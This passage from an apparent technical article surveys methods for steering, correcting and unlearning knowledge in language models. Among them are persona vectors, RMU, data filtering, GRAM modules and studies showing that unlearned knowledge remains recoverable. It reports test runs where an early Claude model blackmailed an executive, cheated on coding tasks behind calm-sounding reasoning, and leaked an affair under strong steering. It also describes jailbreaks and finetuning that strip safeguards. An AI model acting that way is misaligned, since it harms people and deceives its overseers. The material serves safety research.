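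Persona vectors, from 2025, apply the idea to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an automated process that starts from a plain-language description of a trait and produces two groups of activations, one with the trait and one without. The persona vector v is the difference between the two groups' averages, and averaging reduces the effect of quirks in any single pair of prompts. A negative α suppresses the trait. The developer can also measure how far the activations point along v without changing the model, as a warning that the trait is appearing.

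Anthropic has tried something similar on a much more capable model, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a test like the one that revealed blackmail by Claude 4, the model blackmailed an executive in 22% of runs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*, strengthening a "calm" vector lowered the rate, and strengthening a "desperate" vector raised it. The same vectors changed how often the model cheated on programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly.

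When steered more strongly with the "desperate" vector, the model sometimes cheated while its reasoning sounded calm and methodical. The text alone showed no sign of desperation, but the vector makes it measurable. This is good evidence that detachable parts help developers inspect a model, even if they never use them to steer a deployed one.

### When α is too large

A small example shows why more steering isn't always better. Suppose two unrelated inputs have hidden states of length 10 at right angles to each other. The cosine of the angle between them is 0, whereas it would be 1 if they pointed in the same direction. Adding the same steering vector to both, at right angles to each, raises the cosine to 25/125, or 0.2, if the vector has length 5, and to 900/1,000, or 0.9, if it has length 30. With the longer vector, the later layers receive nearly the same direction whatever the user asked,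 so they have much less information about the question.

For this reason, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* measures strength relative to the model's normal activations. It divides v by its own length and sets α to a coefficient c times the average length of a set of ordinary activations:

h′ = h + αv/‖v‖

In the example, the weaker addition corresponds to c = 0.5 and the stronger one to c = 3.

Strong steering can also replace one kind of misconduct with another. In Anthropic's experiment, a moderate amount of the "angry" vector increased blackmail. A large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which gave away its leverage. A developer who measured only the blackmail rate might have mistaken this change for an improvement.

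Researchers have started to design methods that account for a correction's side effects. *CANS* (2026) multiplies the activation of each neuron j in the feed-forward networks by its own coefficient αⱼ, where αⱼ = 1 changes nothing. It uses gradients to estimate how much adjusting each coefficient would move the output in the desired direction, and weighs that benefit against a penalty for disturbing what the model already does. This applies a limited amount of change to the neurons where it helps most, instead of pushing every hidden state the same way.

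### Neurons as ready-made steering vectors

An ordinary steering vector has no scope classifier. It is added to a recipe as readily as to a threat, unless the developer builds something to switch it on and off. Individual neurons come with a switch of their own. A neuron j in a feed-forward network contributes

aⱼ(x)wⱼ

to the hidden state, where wⱼ is a fixed output vector and aⱼ(x) is an activation that depends on the input. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore describe a neuron as a steering vector gated by context.

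Their study for Anthropic compared these output vectors with trained steering methods in open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activated them most and descriptions of what they do. The chosen vectors steered behaviour about as well as the trained methods. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

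Rough equality is useful here because the neurons need no training. The developer can also look up what activates a neuron before using it. But the gate is kept only if the developer scales the neuron's own activation, as *CANS* does, instead of adding wⱼ to every hidden state. With scaling, a silent neuron contributes nothing, whatever its coefficient.

Even a gated neuron can contribute to several facts. In Llama 3.1 8B, Shone and Dunlap found one that adds "John" when the subject is either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the Gospel writer. Their companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reports that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. So changing neurons looks more promising for shifting a topic or a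 tendency than for replacing a single fact.

### Steering towards the fault during training

Finetuning on otherwise useful data can teach a model a trait that the developer doesn't want. Persona vectors can also help prevent this, by pushing the model towards the trait during training. The textbook's explanation is that the weights don't have to learn the trait because the vector already supplies it.

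Suppose t measures how far a model's activations point along a vector for flattery. The model starts at t = 0, and fitting the training data requires t = 5. Ordinary finetuning changes the weights until they produce t = 5. If the developer instead adds 5 along that vector throughout training, the activations already fit the data in this respect, so the gradient doesn't push the weights toward flattery. When the developer stops adding the vector after training, t falls back to 0.

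The result depends on how much the developer adds. If the developer adds only 3, the weights learn the remaining 2. If the developer adds 7, the weights learn −2, and the finished model flatters less than the original did. The real process has many dimensions, so the data might teach flattery along a direction that v doesn't cover.

This avoids the main drawbacks of steering a deployed model, since users get a model with nothing added to its activations. But the developer has to know before training begins which trait the data will teach. Inoculation prompting applies the same idea using a sentence in the prompt instead of a vector.

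### Subtracting a task vector

The difference between two models can also be a detachable part. Turner and colleagues list the work of Ilharco and colleagues (2023) as the counterpart of steering for weights. Instead of comparing activations on two prompts, it compares the weights before and after finetuning:

τ = θ\_finetuned − θ\_base

Adding τ to the base model gives the finetuned one. To reduce toxicity, a developer deliberately finetunes a copy on toxic text, computes τ, and moves the base model the other way:

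θ\_new = θ\_base − λτ

The coefficient λ controls the strength of the correction, as α does in steering. The method is attractive because toxic text is easy to collect, while examples of ideal behaviour in every situation are not. The correction is subtractive in aim, because it puts nothing in the toxicity's place, but the developer can store τ as a separate file and add λτ back to restore the original weights exactly. If the finetuning used LoRA, the file is small. Nutter and colleagues used the same arithmetic with a plus sign to transfer the effect of document training to a finished chat model.

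A copy finetuned on toxic text learns more than toxicity, however. It may also get better at informal English or at following an argument in a forum, and subtracting the whole of τ takes some of that away too. Ethos, a method that Gao and colleagues published in 2024, tries to separate the useful components from the unwanted ones. It factorises an original weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are directions at right angles to one another, and expresses the task vector for that matrix in those directions:

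G = UᵀτV

Ethos then sets the small entries of G to zero, on the assumption that finetuning on toxic text changes the toxic components most. It converts the filtered matrix G̃ back and subtracts only that:

W′ = W − λUG̃Vᵀ

If G had only two nonzero entries, 4 and 0.5, plain subtraction with λ = 1 would remove both, while Ethos would remove only the 4. But Ethos sorts entries by size as a proxy for meaning, so it would treat a useful skill as unwanted if the toxic text happened to exercise it heavily, and it would leave in a faint but harmful association.

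### Who can leave the correction off

All of this helps a developer who runs the model on its own servers. The model's users can't delete an entry from SERAC's store or set α to zero. They can only look for questions that the correction doesn't cover.

Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without a detachable correction. SERAC leaves its base model unchanged, so running it without the wrapper restores every fault. The same is true of a correction in the system prompt, a steering vector or an unmerged LoRA adapter. A developer can make removal less convenient by merging the correction into the weights before release. A steering vector with a fixed α becomes an extra constant in one layer, and θ\_base − λτ looks like any other set of weights. But someone with the merged model can still finetune it or apply their own steering vector in the opposite direction.

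The value of a removable correction depends on who can remove it. It hardly matters if a stranger restores an outdated fact on a private copy, but a single copy that restores instructions for building a weapon could be enough to help someone build one. Once the weights are public, a correction that leaves the base model intact offers almost no protection against this. Training the change into the weights doesn't automatically solve the problem, since Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

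## The case for removing dangerous knowledge instead

A developer can correct a model's false belief by supplying the truth, but dangerous knowledge is usually true, so there is no error to correct. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous questions or block them with a classifier, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone who gets past the safeguard can still extract it.

Users get past safeguards with jailbreaks, and people who have a model's weights can train the safeguards away. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that several hundred finetuning steps or fewer can consistently undo existing protections against tampering. The argument for removal is that neither a jailbreak nor a short finetuning run can recover knowledge the model doesn't have.

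Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning, or they can prevent the model from learning it. Unlearning takes much less compute, but there is better evidence that prevention works.

### Gradient ascent and how it goes wrong

Most unlearning methods start with two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep.

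Ordinary training lowers a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the training text. Gradient ascent instead raises this loss on the forget set. Because −log p has no upper limit, the method has no natural stopping point. A model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores to probabilities, and gradient ascent pushes down an unwanted token's score with a force proportional to 1 − p. This force rises from 0.1 when p is 0.9 to 0.99 when p is 0.01, so it is strongest when the model has almost stopped producing the token. The same weights also produce ordinary language, so continued pushing damages that too, as happened to Llama-2-7B in *Editing as Unlearning*.

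Gradient ascent also doesn't reverse the original training, although it runs the training rule backwards. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to mid-2026, concludes that it moves the weights along a new path and leaves the model's representations largely intact. It can therefore ruin a model's performance without removing what the model learned.

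*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a simple repair. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to an unwanted answer, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. The new loss is

L = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss can't fall below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits that lower bound for the method's greater stability. Differentiating the loss shows why it helps. Each step equals the gradient ascent step multiplied by

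2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r and this factor are both 1, so the first step is identical to gradient ascent. With β = 1, the factor has dropped to about 0.02 by the time the answer has become a hundred times less likely, and training has nearly stopped pushing its probability down. The factor falls more slowly when β is small. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.77 at the same point.

### Scrambling the activations

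RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the activations in the middle of the model, whereas gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation work on its outputs. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU along with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, cyber and chemical hazards. The team chose questions close to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous themselves, and spent over $200,000 on writing them.

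Let M(t) be the hidden state at a chosen layer for token t. RMU trains the model to minimise

L = average of ‖M\_new(t) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖M\_new(t) − M\_old(t)‖² over the retain set

Here u is a random unit vector that stays fixed during training, and c sets its scale. The first term pushes the hidden states for hazardous text towards c·u. The second term keeps the hidden states for harmless text close to their original values, and α sets how much this term counts. Training changes the weights of only three layers.

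The forget set consisted of research papers for biology and passages from code repositories for cybersecurity. The retain set was general Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues had prepared harmless biology and computing texts to use as retain sets, but RMU worked better when the retained text was very different from the forgotten text, because the model could otherwise relearn what it was supposed to forget.

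RMU is the best-known method for removing dangerous knowledge, yet it works by adding a training target, c·u, for the model's hidden states on hazardous text. If the first term of its loss reached zero, every token of that text would produce the same hidden state, and the later layers could no longer distinguish one question about viruses from another. Too strong a steering vector has a similar effect on all inputs, but RMU trains the weights to produce it on one subject. RMU still aims to remove knowledge, since c·u contains no information that could replace what the model knew. For the same reason, the model doesn't learn to tell users anything untrue, so RMU avoids the honesty problem of false documents.

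The original results and models are now dated. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. Guessing would score 25%. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

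Three older unlearning methods did much worse than RMU on Zephyr-7B. SCRUB lowered the model's biology score the most of the three, but only to 43.8%. It also cut the model's score on a conversation test from 7.33 to 1.43, whereas RMU left it at 7.10.

Li and colleagues also ran an automated jailbreak on two questions. It extracted the answers from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. Two questions are weak evidence, though. Li and colleagues also left finetuning attacks out of their threat model, reasoning that a company that keeps its weights private can always run unlearning last, just before it serves the model. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model whose weights anyone can download.

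Shankar and colleagues argue that only true forgetting is an adequate defence when the knowledge is hazardous. They define true forgetting as making the treated model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set, and none of the methods they reviewed achieves this. They also criticise the standard benchmarks, including WMDP, for measuring whether a model stops giving answers and not whether anyone can recover them.

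### Leaving the documents out

Filtering the training data avoids this difficulty, because a model that never read the documents has no knowledge from them to suppress. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on biology relevant to weapons.

The researchers first had Llama 3.3 70B list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A plain text search then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. This cleared about 92% of the documents with very little computation. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then check the flagged ones and discard only those it classified as dangerous. The whole process took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, and the classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

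The researchers then pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed everything the text search had flagged, without using the classifier. Their weak filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in midtraining. They trained a third version of the model on unfiltered text.

A model can do well on WMDP's biology questions without any knowledge of biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. So to measure the result, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version without showing the model the options side by side, and compared the probability it assigned to each answer separately.

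On that version, the filtered models scored at chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they got fewer right than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard, suppressed the hazardous knowledge slightly more than filtering did. Circuit breaking resembles RMU and trains LoRA adapters to make the activations for hazardous text perpendicular to their original direction while leaving those for harmless text unchanged. Neither filtering nor circuit breaking did much harm to general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

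Filtering did much better than post-training safeguards once the researchers attacked the models. They finetuned each model on hazardous biology papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two chips. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this finetuning. Circuit breaking also failed quickly under finetuning on harmless Wikipedia text, which didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

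10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more for very little money. They think the attacker's main obstacle may be finding good training text, which could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. That would stop many individuals, but not a well-funded group.

A filtered model can also still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented it from using the abstracts this way, and the combination gave the best overall protection across the attacks. But no defense they tried held up when a model was first finetuned and then asked the questions with the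 abstract supplied.

This is less of a problem than it may seem, since a person who has found the right paper can read it without a model's help. It could even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could serve everyone a filtered model and connect that model to a database of dual-use research only for trusted users, much as SERAC supplies corrections from a store outside the model.

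The same researchers tried adding false documents about biological threats to the training data and found no compelling evidence that this improved on filtering alone.

Filtering seems to work much better for removing knowledge than for changing dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering out toxic text has sometimes left models less resistant to certain attacks. They suspect that models learn precise technical facts from a small set of documents, so filtering out those documents removes the facts, whereas models can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help criminals from almost anywhere. Tice and colleagues' results fit this idea, since filtering out discussion of AI improved behavior less than adding good examples did.

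### Putting the danger in a removable module

Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities. A developer who wants to offer advanced virology to a vetted laboratory but not to everyone else would have to pretrain twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) presents GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method meant to produce both versions from one training run. Researchers at AE Studio developed it with researchers at Anthropic.

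GRAM adds several small modules to the MLP in every layer, one for each kind of dual-use knowledge. The layer's output is the sum

h\_out = E₁(h\_in) + m₂E₂(h\_in) + … + m\_N E\_N(h\_in)

E₁ is the general MLP, which is always on. The others are the modules, and each m is 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off.

When the model trains on a virology paper, the general weights and the virology module work together to predict the next token. Training always updates the module but updates the general weights only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. Training on general text always updates the general weights, and occasionally switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without it. The developer can later remove the virology knowledge by deleting the module.

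Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio. A ratio of 1 means a model predicts a given kind of text as well as an ordinary model trained on everything, and 0.6 means it does as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training.

The first GRAM experiment used a tiny model and two million children's stories on 48 topics, with modules for four of the topics. GRAM scored 0.95 on topics whose module was on, compared with 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. With the relevant module off, it scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, while a model trained without such stories scored 0.65. Even perfect removal doesn't bring the score near zero, because a model trained on thousands of other stories can predict much of a story about a deadline.

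The more realistic test trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. The general weights learned from half of the dual-use batches, but deleting a module still removed the knowledge nearly as well as filtering, and performance on general text stayed close to the ordinary model's. When the researchers finetuned the models on hazardous text, GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. A model treated with MaxEnt, an unlearning method, recovered almost to the ordinary model's level.

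However, that attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

A simpler design did about as well on these tests. The developer filters the base model's training data, then teaches each kind of dual-use knowledge to a separate LoRA adapter. But Roland and colleagues found that the adapters interfered with one another when several were on at once. GRAM's four modules worked together without loss, so one training run could give 16 combinations of abilities.

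GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) warns that labelling harmful text is expensive at scale and that a large model could learn something dangerous from even a little mislabelled material. Roland and colleagues simulated the problem by removing the labels from half of their data. Filtering has to treat unlabelled text as harmless, so the model trains on any dangerous text it contains. GRAM also trains on the unlabelled text, but with every module on, and the relevant module learns the most from it. In this test, GRAM removed the dangerous knowledge considerably more thoroughly than filtering did. Real labelling mistakes are probably less random than these, since the documents a classifier misses are likely to have something in common.

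GRAM puts the dangerous knowledge in a detachable part of the model, whereas SERAC and corrective LoRA adapters put the correction there. A developer could publish the model without that part, and anyone who downloaded it would have no correction to turn off.

GRAM is only a research result so far. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't used it in any production model and may never do so. The experiments went up to 5 billion parameters. Relative to an ordinary model of the same size, the gap between keeping and removing a capability widened as models grew, but the larger models were still better than the smaller ones at the capabilities they were supposed to lack. The tests measured how well the models predict text, not whether they could help someone do harm, and the researchers haven't yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant.

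### What removal costs

Filtering and GRAM both have to start before pretraining, so neither can help with an existing model. A developer who discovers a new kind of hazard must wait for the next full training run to use either method. Running the filter takes little compute, but acting on its results requires a full pretraining run. Unlearning is the only subtractive method that can repair a finished model, but it is also the least reliable of them.

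Removal also discards harmless material. In O'Brien and colleagues' midtraining data, the text search flagged 9.4% of documents, but the classifier would have removed only 5.0%. The classifier would therefore have kept, as acceptable, nearly half of what the strong filter removed at that stage. The researchers chose to filter too much rather than too little, and expect better classifiers to reduce the waste.

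Better classifiers won't help where the same knowledge has good and bad uses. RMU left general biology and computer science mostly intact but damaged introductory virology and computer security, which vaccine researchers and security staff need. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the added safety would be worth the loss. Anthropic suggests that some dangerous abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them.

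Li and colleagues propose keeping two models, an unlearned one for the public and the original for approved users. This protects legitimate work, but the company has to verify who its customers are and what they want, and guard the original model. GRAM would allow more precise control over access, since a virologist could have the virology module without the one for cyberattacks, but it wouldn't make customers any easier to vet.

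### Removing falsehoods

Removal might also be useful for ordinary errors, even though a true replacement is available and adding it ought to work better. Fore, Singh and colleagues (2024) directly compared removal and addition in *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models*. They finetuned Llama-2-7B on false claims about climate change until it produced statements like "Global warming is a hoax", and then tried to repair it.

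The two additive repairs were finetuning the model on true claims and retrieving true claims to put in the prompt. The subtractive repairs made the model unlearn the false claims, either by plain gradient ascent or by gradient difference, which also trains on material the model should retain. GPT-4-Turbo judged whether each answer matched a reference claim, contradicted it or did neither.

| Model | Matches true claims (%) | Contradicts true claims (%) | Matches false claims (%) |
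|---|---|---|---|
| Before the false claims | 60 | 6 | 11 |
| After the false claims | 31 | 42 | 38 |
| Finetuning on true claims | 59 | 18 | 22 |
| True claims in the prompt | 59 | 23 | 26 |
| Gradient difference | 41 | 11 | 17 |
| Gradient ascent | 24 | 45 | 26 |

Fore and colleagues conclude that unlearning false examples reduces harmful answers more effectively than finetuning on true ones. Gradient difference, an unlearning method, produced the fewest contradictions and repeated the fewest false claims. But it was much less likely than finetuning to give the right answer, and almost half of its answers to questions about true claims neither matched nor contradicted the reference. Which method is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an unhelpful one.

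The result also supports pure removal less than it first appears to. Gradient ascent, which only lowers the probability of the false claims, did worse than finetuning on all three measures. It left the model slightly worse at answering questions about true claims than it was before the repair.

The setting also favoured unlearning. The model had learned about climate change in pretraining and acquired the false claims only in a final round of finetuning. Fore and colleagues suggest that it therefore had accurate information to fall back on once the false claims became less likely. If a misconception ran through the pretraining data, the model would have no such fallback. Similarly, in the newer *Editing as Unlearning*, gradient ascent did far less damage when the facts to forget came from recent finetuning.

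## Whether added information displaces old knowledge or only covers it

In Fore and colleagues' climate model, accurate knowledge may have survived underneath the false claims and helped with the repair. But if the older knowledge is how to make a virus more dangerous, its survival is the problem that needs fixing.

A correction covers old knowledge if the model answers differently but could still produce the old answer under other conditions, and displaces it if nobody can get the old answer back without teaching it to the model again. A test may not distinguish the two cases, because a model gets the question wrong whether it has lost the fact or merely fails to state it. The essay *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* treats removal as a goal of its own, which is clearly useful if a model may have memorised facts that would help someone build a bioweapon.

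Researchers have suspected for some time that most training after pretraining covers old knowledge without displacing it. O'Brien and colleagues open *Deep Ignorance* by quoting Jain and colleagues (2023), who describe finetuning as rarely changing a model's underlying capabilities and typically adding a thin "wrapper" on top of them.

### Training on false biology

Adversarial addition is a proposal to counter dangerous knowledge in a model by training it on many false accounts of, for example, a laboratory procedure. The model might then give any of these accounts, and a person hoping to misuse it wouldn't know which to trust.

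O'Brien and colleagues extended their filtering experiments by teaching models incorrect information. Filtering had already made their models hard to retrain on hazardous biology. They hypothesised that adding incorrect information would make retraining even harder, presumably because an attacker would have to correct errors as well as supply facts.

To produce the false documents, they took the biology papers that WMDP's creators had collected for unlearning, about 24,000 documents, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite them in two ways:

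- The weak version was supposed to look plausible to a non-expert. Claude kept common-knowledge biology as it was, but changed anything at college level or above by swapping numbers, organisms, genes and chemicals for wrong ones, and sometimes made up words. The sample passage in the prompt describes the anthrax bacterium as cone-shaped.
- The strong version kept the subject of each paragraph and replaced nearly everything about it with terms from school lessons on the cell. The instructions said that the result should be somewhat nonsensical, and the sample passage calls anthrax "a nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial virus".

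The researchers mixed these documents into midtraining and compared the resulting models with models that had only had their data filtered.

The false documents did not substantially suppress the knowledge that the tests measured. They did seem to slow relearning slightly when the researchers finetuned the models on real hazardous biology and tested them with multiple-choice questions. Under the other attacks and tests, the documents did not help and sometimes made things worse. Training on them often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. This surprised O'Brien and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues at Anthropic had already reported a successful proof of concept.

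### Why scores might rise after reading nonsense

Models shouldn't be able to learn correct answers from documents containing incorrect biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models instead gained a general familiarity with biological language, which let them exploit patterns in the test.

Their own analysis shows that models can exploit the test. They gave three other models the four answer options for each WMDP biology question without the question itself. Guessing would score 25%, but these models scored between 50% and 55%. On 405 questions, nearly a third of the total, all three chose the right answer. The table shows how much easier those questions were for the models in the study.

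| Model | All questions (%) | Questions guessable from the options (%) | Remaining questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

The filtered models still scored well above chance on the remaining questions. They may have kept some real knowledge, or those questions may still contain clues to the answers.

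Practice at multiple-choice tests can't explain much. When O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 general multiple-choice documents, both gained only about two points on the harder biology questions. So if the explanation is right, the false documents must have mattered because they were about biology. The explanation also fits the results a bit awkwardly, since the documents seemed to help only on a multiple-choice test, where one would expect shortcuts to be easiest.

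A more mundane possibility is that a filtered model learned some true background from documents that were false in their details. The rewriting instructions for the weak version deliberately preserved elementary biology, and both versions brought back names and terms that the filter was meant to keep out. Such learning would account for a small rise, though O'Brien and colleagues don't test for it.

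There was also little room for scores to fall. On the version of the test that scores each answer separately, the unfiltered model got 36.3% right and the filtered models were already at chance, so almost any change from the false documents would have to be an increase. The relearning tests are more informative because retraining can raise the score of a model that starts at chance.

### What the false documents didn't test

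The experiment compared filtered models with and without the false documents. Because these models had missed most of the true material, the comparison tests whether falsehoods can keep a model from learning something later, which they seem barely able to do. It doesn't test whether falsehoods can overwrite dangerous knowledge that a model already has, as someone fixing a finished model would need them to.

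The false biology experiment was also not a good test of synthetic document finetuning. O'Brien and colleagues think their unstructured method, which rewrote each document separately, probably failed to give the models any coherent false belief. One rewrite might give a virus the wrong host while another gave it a different wrong host, so the model had no consistent claim to learn. Their explanation is likely, since Slocum and colleagues needed consistent documents to produce strong beliefs and used 40,000 of them for a single fact, while the false biology had fewer than that for an entire field.

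A better attempt would be to write one consistent false account of each dangerous topic and generate many documents from it. That would cost more and require experts to decide what the false account should say. A false claim about biology, such as how a virus enters a cell, would also have to fit with everything the model has correctly learned about cells, a difficulty the baking-temperature experiments didn't have. Slocum and colleagues had the least success with claims that conflict with a large body of other knowledge.

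The WMDP questions would still be a poor way to judge the result, because they measure whether a model ranks the right answer above three wrong ones. Spoiling knowledge is meant to make a person who follows the model's instructions fail. A model could pick the right answer while giving useless instructions, or pick a wrong answer while giving instructions that work.

### Wrong help and generic help

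O'Brien and colleagues came closer to measuring this in a smaller experiment on two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one of which other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They had Claude rewrite answers to harmful requests into ones that looked cooperative but gave thoroughly wrong instructions, then trained the models on the rewritten answers. GPT-4o graded the models' answers to 250 new requests under various attacks. The grade depended on both whether the model tried to comply and whether its help was correct, so a confidently wrong answer would have counted in the defence's favour.

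The training was largely ineffective, while circuit breaking worked. The models were tiny by current standards, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that the finding extends to large ones. The training might fail because a model can't learn from bad instructions for one task what the wrong instructions for a different task would be. It can more easily learn from such examples to cooperate than to give wrong instructions.

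An older approach, described by Eldan and Russinovich in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), avoids falsehoods by training a model to give generic answers where it would have given specific ones from the novels. If the model would normally complete a sentence about Harry's friends with "Ron and Hermione", the training steers it towards a completion that would suit any boy's friends. Unlike false biology, a generic answer doesn't mislead anyone. It is also easier to produce consistently, because the target is roughly what a model would write if it had never been trained on the books.

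But the target was knowledge that the model already had. Training the model to prefer "his friends" to "Ron and Hermione" rewards it for a different output, and the easiest way to produce that output may be to leave the memory intact and stop using it. O'Brien and colleagues list the paper among finetuning-based unlearning methods, and describe existing unlearning methods as generally vulnerable to attack. Finding out whether a given model has lost the knowledge or only stopped using it requires checking what the model still stores, not just what it answers.

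### Under the unlearned answers

Shone and Dunlap did this for hazardous cybersecurity knowledge in their November 2026 study for Anthropic, which examined public checkpoints, or saved copies, of models that had gone through unlearning. They tested 23 checkpoints on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, which has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026). By the usual measure, unlearning had worked, since accuracy had dropped towards chance while general performance held up.

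Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 checkpoints, the correct answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. A model that had lost the knowledge and was guessing among four options would rank the correct answer first about a quarter of the time.

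Many questions in the biology part of the same benchmark can be answered from clues in the options, so a correct answer can rank first because of its wording. But the same clues would have been available in the ordinary test, where the treated models did badly. The other nine checkpoints' poor rankings don't show that they forgot cleanly, because a model with badly damaged language ability would also rank answers poorly.

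The study found that unlearning methods lower accuracy in two ways. The methods that score best on the standard test work like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently on certain inputs. According to Infobae, some neurons become 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text after unlearning, but stay weak on other text. These neurons output noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer.

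An example with invented numbers shows how this could ruin an answer without changing what the model has stored. Suppose the hidden state that carries the answer has a length of 10, and each of 40 neurons normally adds a vector of length 0.1 in an unrelated direction. Together they add a vector of length about 0.6 (0.1 × √40), which is too small to matter much. If their activations grow fiftyfold, they add a vector of length about 32, three times as long as the hidden state itself. When the model is asked for a recipe, the activations stay normal and the neurons still add only about 0.6, so its cooking advice doesn't get worse.

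This is consistent with RMU, which trains the model toward a meaningless target on hazardous text. This also explains why such methods do so little damage on other subjects, since they disturb the model only on the targeted one.

The other group includes gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation, SimNPO (a simplified variant of negative preference optimisation) and TAR, a method intended to resist tampering. With these methods, the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the end. The damage affects cybersecurity text and all other text. O'Brien and colleagues had left TAR out of their own comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier work had found that it resisted finetuning poorly and made models less fluent.

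The strongest evidence that the knowledge survives is causal. In some of the models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought lost answers back, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the group was a few dozen neurons out of about 460,000 and that the recovery was partial. A few dozen neurons are far too few to have supplied all the recovered knowledge, so most of it must have remained elsewhere in the model.

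The study didn't test whether the treated models could help anyone carry out a cyberattack. It covered only openly available checkpoints and the methods used to produce them, not Anthropic's commercial models. As Inc. Russia notes, the results also don't prove that complete removal is impossible.

A week later, Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) described a controlled study that reached a similar conclusion without looking inside the model. Standard tests could suggest that a model had forgotten something, but the researchers got different results when they changed the questions and used strategic prompts. This complements Shone and Dunlap's study, which needed access to the weights and activations and so left room to doubt that an ordinary user, who has only prompts, could use the knowledge they found.

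### Several routes to one fact

A plausible reason is that a model doesn't store a fact in one place. In their companion article, Shone and Dunlap report that models recall facts through several paths.

A toy example illustrates the effect of having several routes. Suppose three routes each add 2 points to the score for "Seattle" when someone asks where the Space Needle is, and "Paris" has 3 points. Seattle leads 6 to 3. Blocking one route leaves Seattle ahead, 4 to 3. Blocking two puts Paris ahead, 3 to 2, and a test would record that the model has forgotten Seattle. But the remaining route still works, and if another question uses it more heavily, so that it adds 4 points, Seattle leads again.

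An edit does no better. Suppose the developer leaves all three routes alone and adds 4 points to Paris, which then wins by 7 to 6. If a rephrased question triggers the edit at only half strength, Paris gets 5 points and Seattle wins again. The developer could make the edit stronger, but it would then affect other towers too, as the matrix example for ROME showed.

Real cases look much like this. When Slocum and colleagues challenged the model edited with AlphaEdit about the Kansas vote, it went back to the true result, which the edit had not removed.

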